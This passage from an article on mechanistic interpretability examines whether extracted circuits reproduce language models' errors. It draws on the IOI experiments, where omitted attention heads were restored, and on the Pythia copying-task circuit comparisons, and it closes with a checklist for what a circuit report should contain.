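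Near-ties explain some of the gaps. On IOI, margin matching reduced the gap from 57 to 40 points for the EAP-IG circuit, but only from 84 to 80 for the hand-built circuit. On the science questions, several gaps shrank or disappeared, although circuits with 5% to 20% of Gemma's connections still had gaps of 15 to 21 points on the easier set.

Giving errors more weight in the search yields a circuit that reproduces more of the model's errors but loses many more of its right answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0% and correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the 100,000 prompts, the circuit reproduced about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers, a loss of roughly 31 right answers for each error gained. A search on equal numbers of errors and right answers had a similar effect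 (44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement).

Adding a fitted constant to the score of each answer option made a circuit in Qwen-2.5 0.5B a better predictor of the model's answers. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement rose from 59.3% to 70.3%. But the constants are not part of the model, so the improvement is not evidence that the circuit contains what caused the errors.

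### Restoring the missing heads

If the hand-built IOI circuit omits the causes of the model's errors, adding the right components back should restore them. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one kind of position, such as the second occurrence of the repeated name. At each step they used gradients to pick promising candidates, then tested them by running the circuit. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised both added heads and any drop of more than half a point in correct agreement.

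The final version added 63 head–position rules to the original 26. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the results were as follows.

| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| With equally many random additions (median) | 29.3% | — |
| With a constant bias towards the wrong name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

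The best random extension reached 41.3%, so adding any heads helps somewhat, but adding the selected ones helps much more. The selected extension matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers, a drop of 0.41 points in correct agreement. Overall agreement therefore rose by 31 prompts in 26,000, or 0.1 points, and the repair would have been barely visible in that figure.

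The extension also worked with resample ablation, which the search had not used. Error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. This is good evidence that the added heads carry information the model uses and do not just compensate for the averages used in mean ablation. The effect on correct agreement is less certain, because on another 5,200 prompts it fell by 0.85 points, more than the limit set for the search. The extended circuit is also more than three times the size of the original, which makes it harder to understand.

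### How the omitted heads change the answer

Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions produced the 137 newly reproduced errors. An attention head computes a *query* at its own position and a *key* at each position it can attend to, and it attends most where the key best matches the query. The missing heads affected both the queries and the keys of the name movers.

The change to the queries involves the object in the sentence. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is Sara, but the extended circuit outputs Courtney, as the model does. The added heads supply information from the word "bone", which changes what the subject-inhibition heads receive about the repeated name. These heads then send a different signal to the name movers, which attend more to Courtney.

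To test this route, the researchers inserted the altered inhibition signal from the extended circuit into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, which then made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. In another test, they replaced the information about the object with information from the same prompt with "snack" as the object. This restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they held the subject-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through subject inhibition, though some takes another route. The tests do not show which property of the object matters.

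Five heads in the first layer, together with later processing, change how the model represents the right name, and therefore the keys that the name movers match against at that position. In one example, the ordinary name movers attend less to the right name, Katie, and a negative name mover attends to it more. Both changes favour the wrong name, Vanessa. Copying only the keys at the right name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while copying the keys from other positions reproduced none. Because 120 plus 35 exceeds 137 by 18, either change was enough by itself on at least 18 prompts.

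These traces partly explain why the model errs, which the low agreement score alone does not. They cover one circuit on one task, and 56 of the 225 errors in the test remain unreproduced. They also show that the original circuit's steps were more accurate than its scope. The same inhibition heads and name movers produce both the right and wrong answers, but the circuit left out some of the inputs that lead to the wrong ones.

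### Different circuits, one computation

If a circuit doesn't reproduce the model's errors, that shows it has left something out. If two circuits differ in structure, that is much weaker evidence that they work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the same copying task. Given a sequence like A B C D … A B C, the model must answer D. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and ran three ACDC searches per set on each model.

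The circuits looked specialised because those for rare words were usually larger, and two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. But repeated searches within one band also found different circuits. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Even so, each circuit was about as accurate on the other samples from its band as on its own sample.

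Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the connections found for only one band of words helped only on that band. They started with the connections common to all five bands, added those found for one band only, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. In the four larger models, connections found for at least three of the five bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

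The researchers also swapped internal states between bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the transfer results because the figures come from each model's best layer, usually close to the last, where the state may already contain the finished answer.

Whole circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rare words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may explain the difference. The study did not include two mechanisms known to differ, so it does not show that the transfer test would detect a difference. Because the four larger models were at least 93% accurate, the results mostly concern how they reach right answers.

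Testing whole components would have hidden most of the variation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, instead of only the selected ones, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Information was flowing through connections the search had not chosen.

The overlap between two circuits does not reliably show whether they work on each other's tasks, so it cannot replace running each circuit on the other's inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that GPT-2 small's circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). The category circuit had a faithfulness ratio of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had a ratio of only 0.20 on categories. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar overlap,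 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

### What a circuit report should contain

A reader can judge a circuit only if the report gives the following:

- **The claim.** State whether the circuit is supposed to explain the model's right answers only or its errors too, and on which inputs.
- **The task.** List the candidate answers, the rule for ties, and how many test prompts the model gets right and wrong.
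- **The circuit.** Give its size and its units. If it consists of particular connections at particular positions, the test should keep only those.
- **The ablation rule.** Say which prompts supplied the replacement values and how many there were, and repeat the test with at least one other rule.
- **The match.** Report correct agreement and error agreement separately, at several sizes chosen in advance. Give a distance from the model's score, such as CMD, and show how much results vary between prompts.
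- **The controls.** Compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size and with a version biased towards wrong answers. Repeat the agreement figures on margin-matched inputs.
- **Removal.** Report what happens to the model without the circuit.
- **Repeated searches.** Run at least three on fresh samples and mark the connections that recur. Before claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms, run each on the other's inputs.
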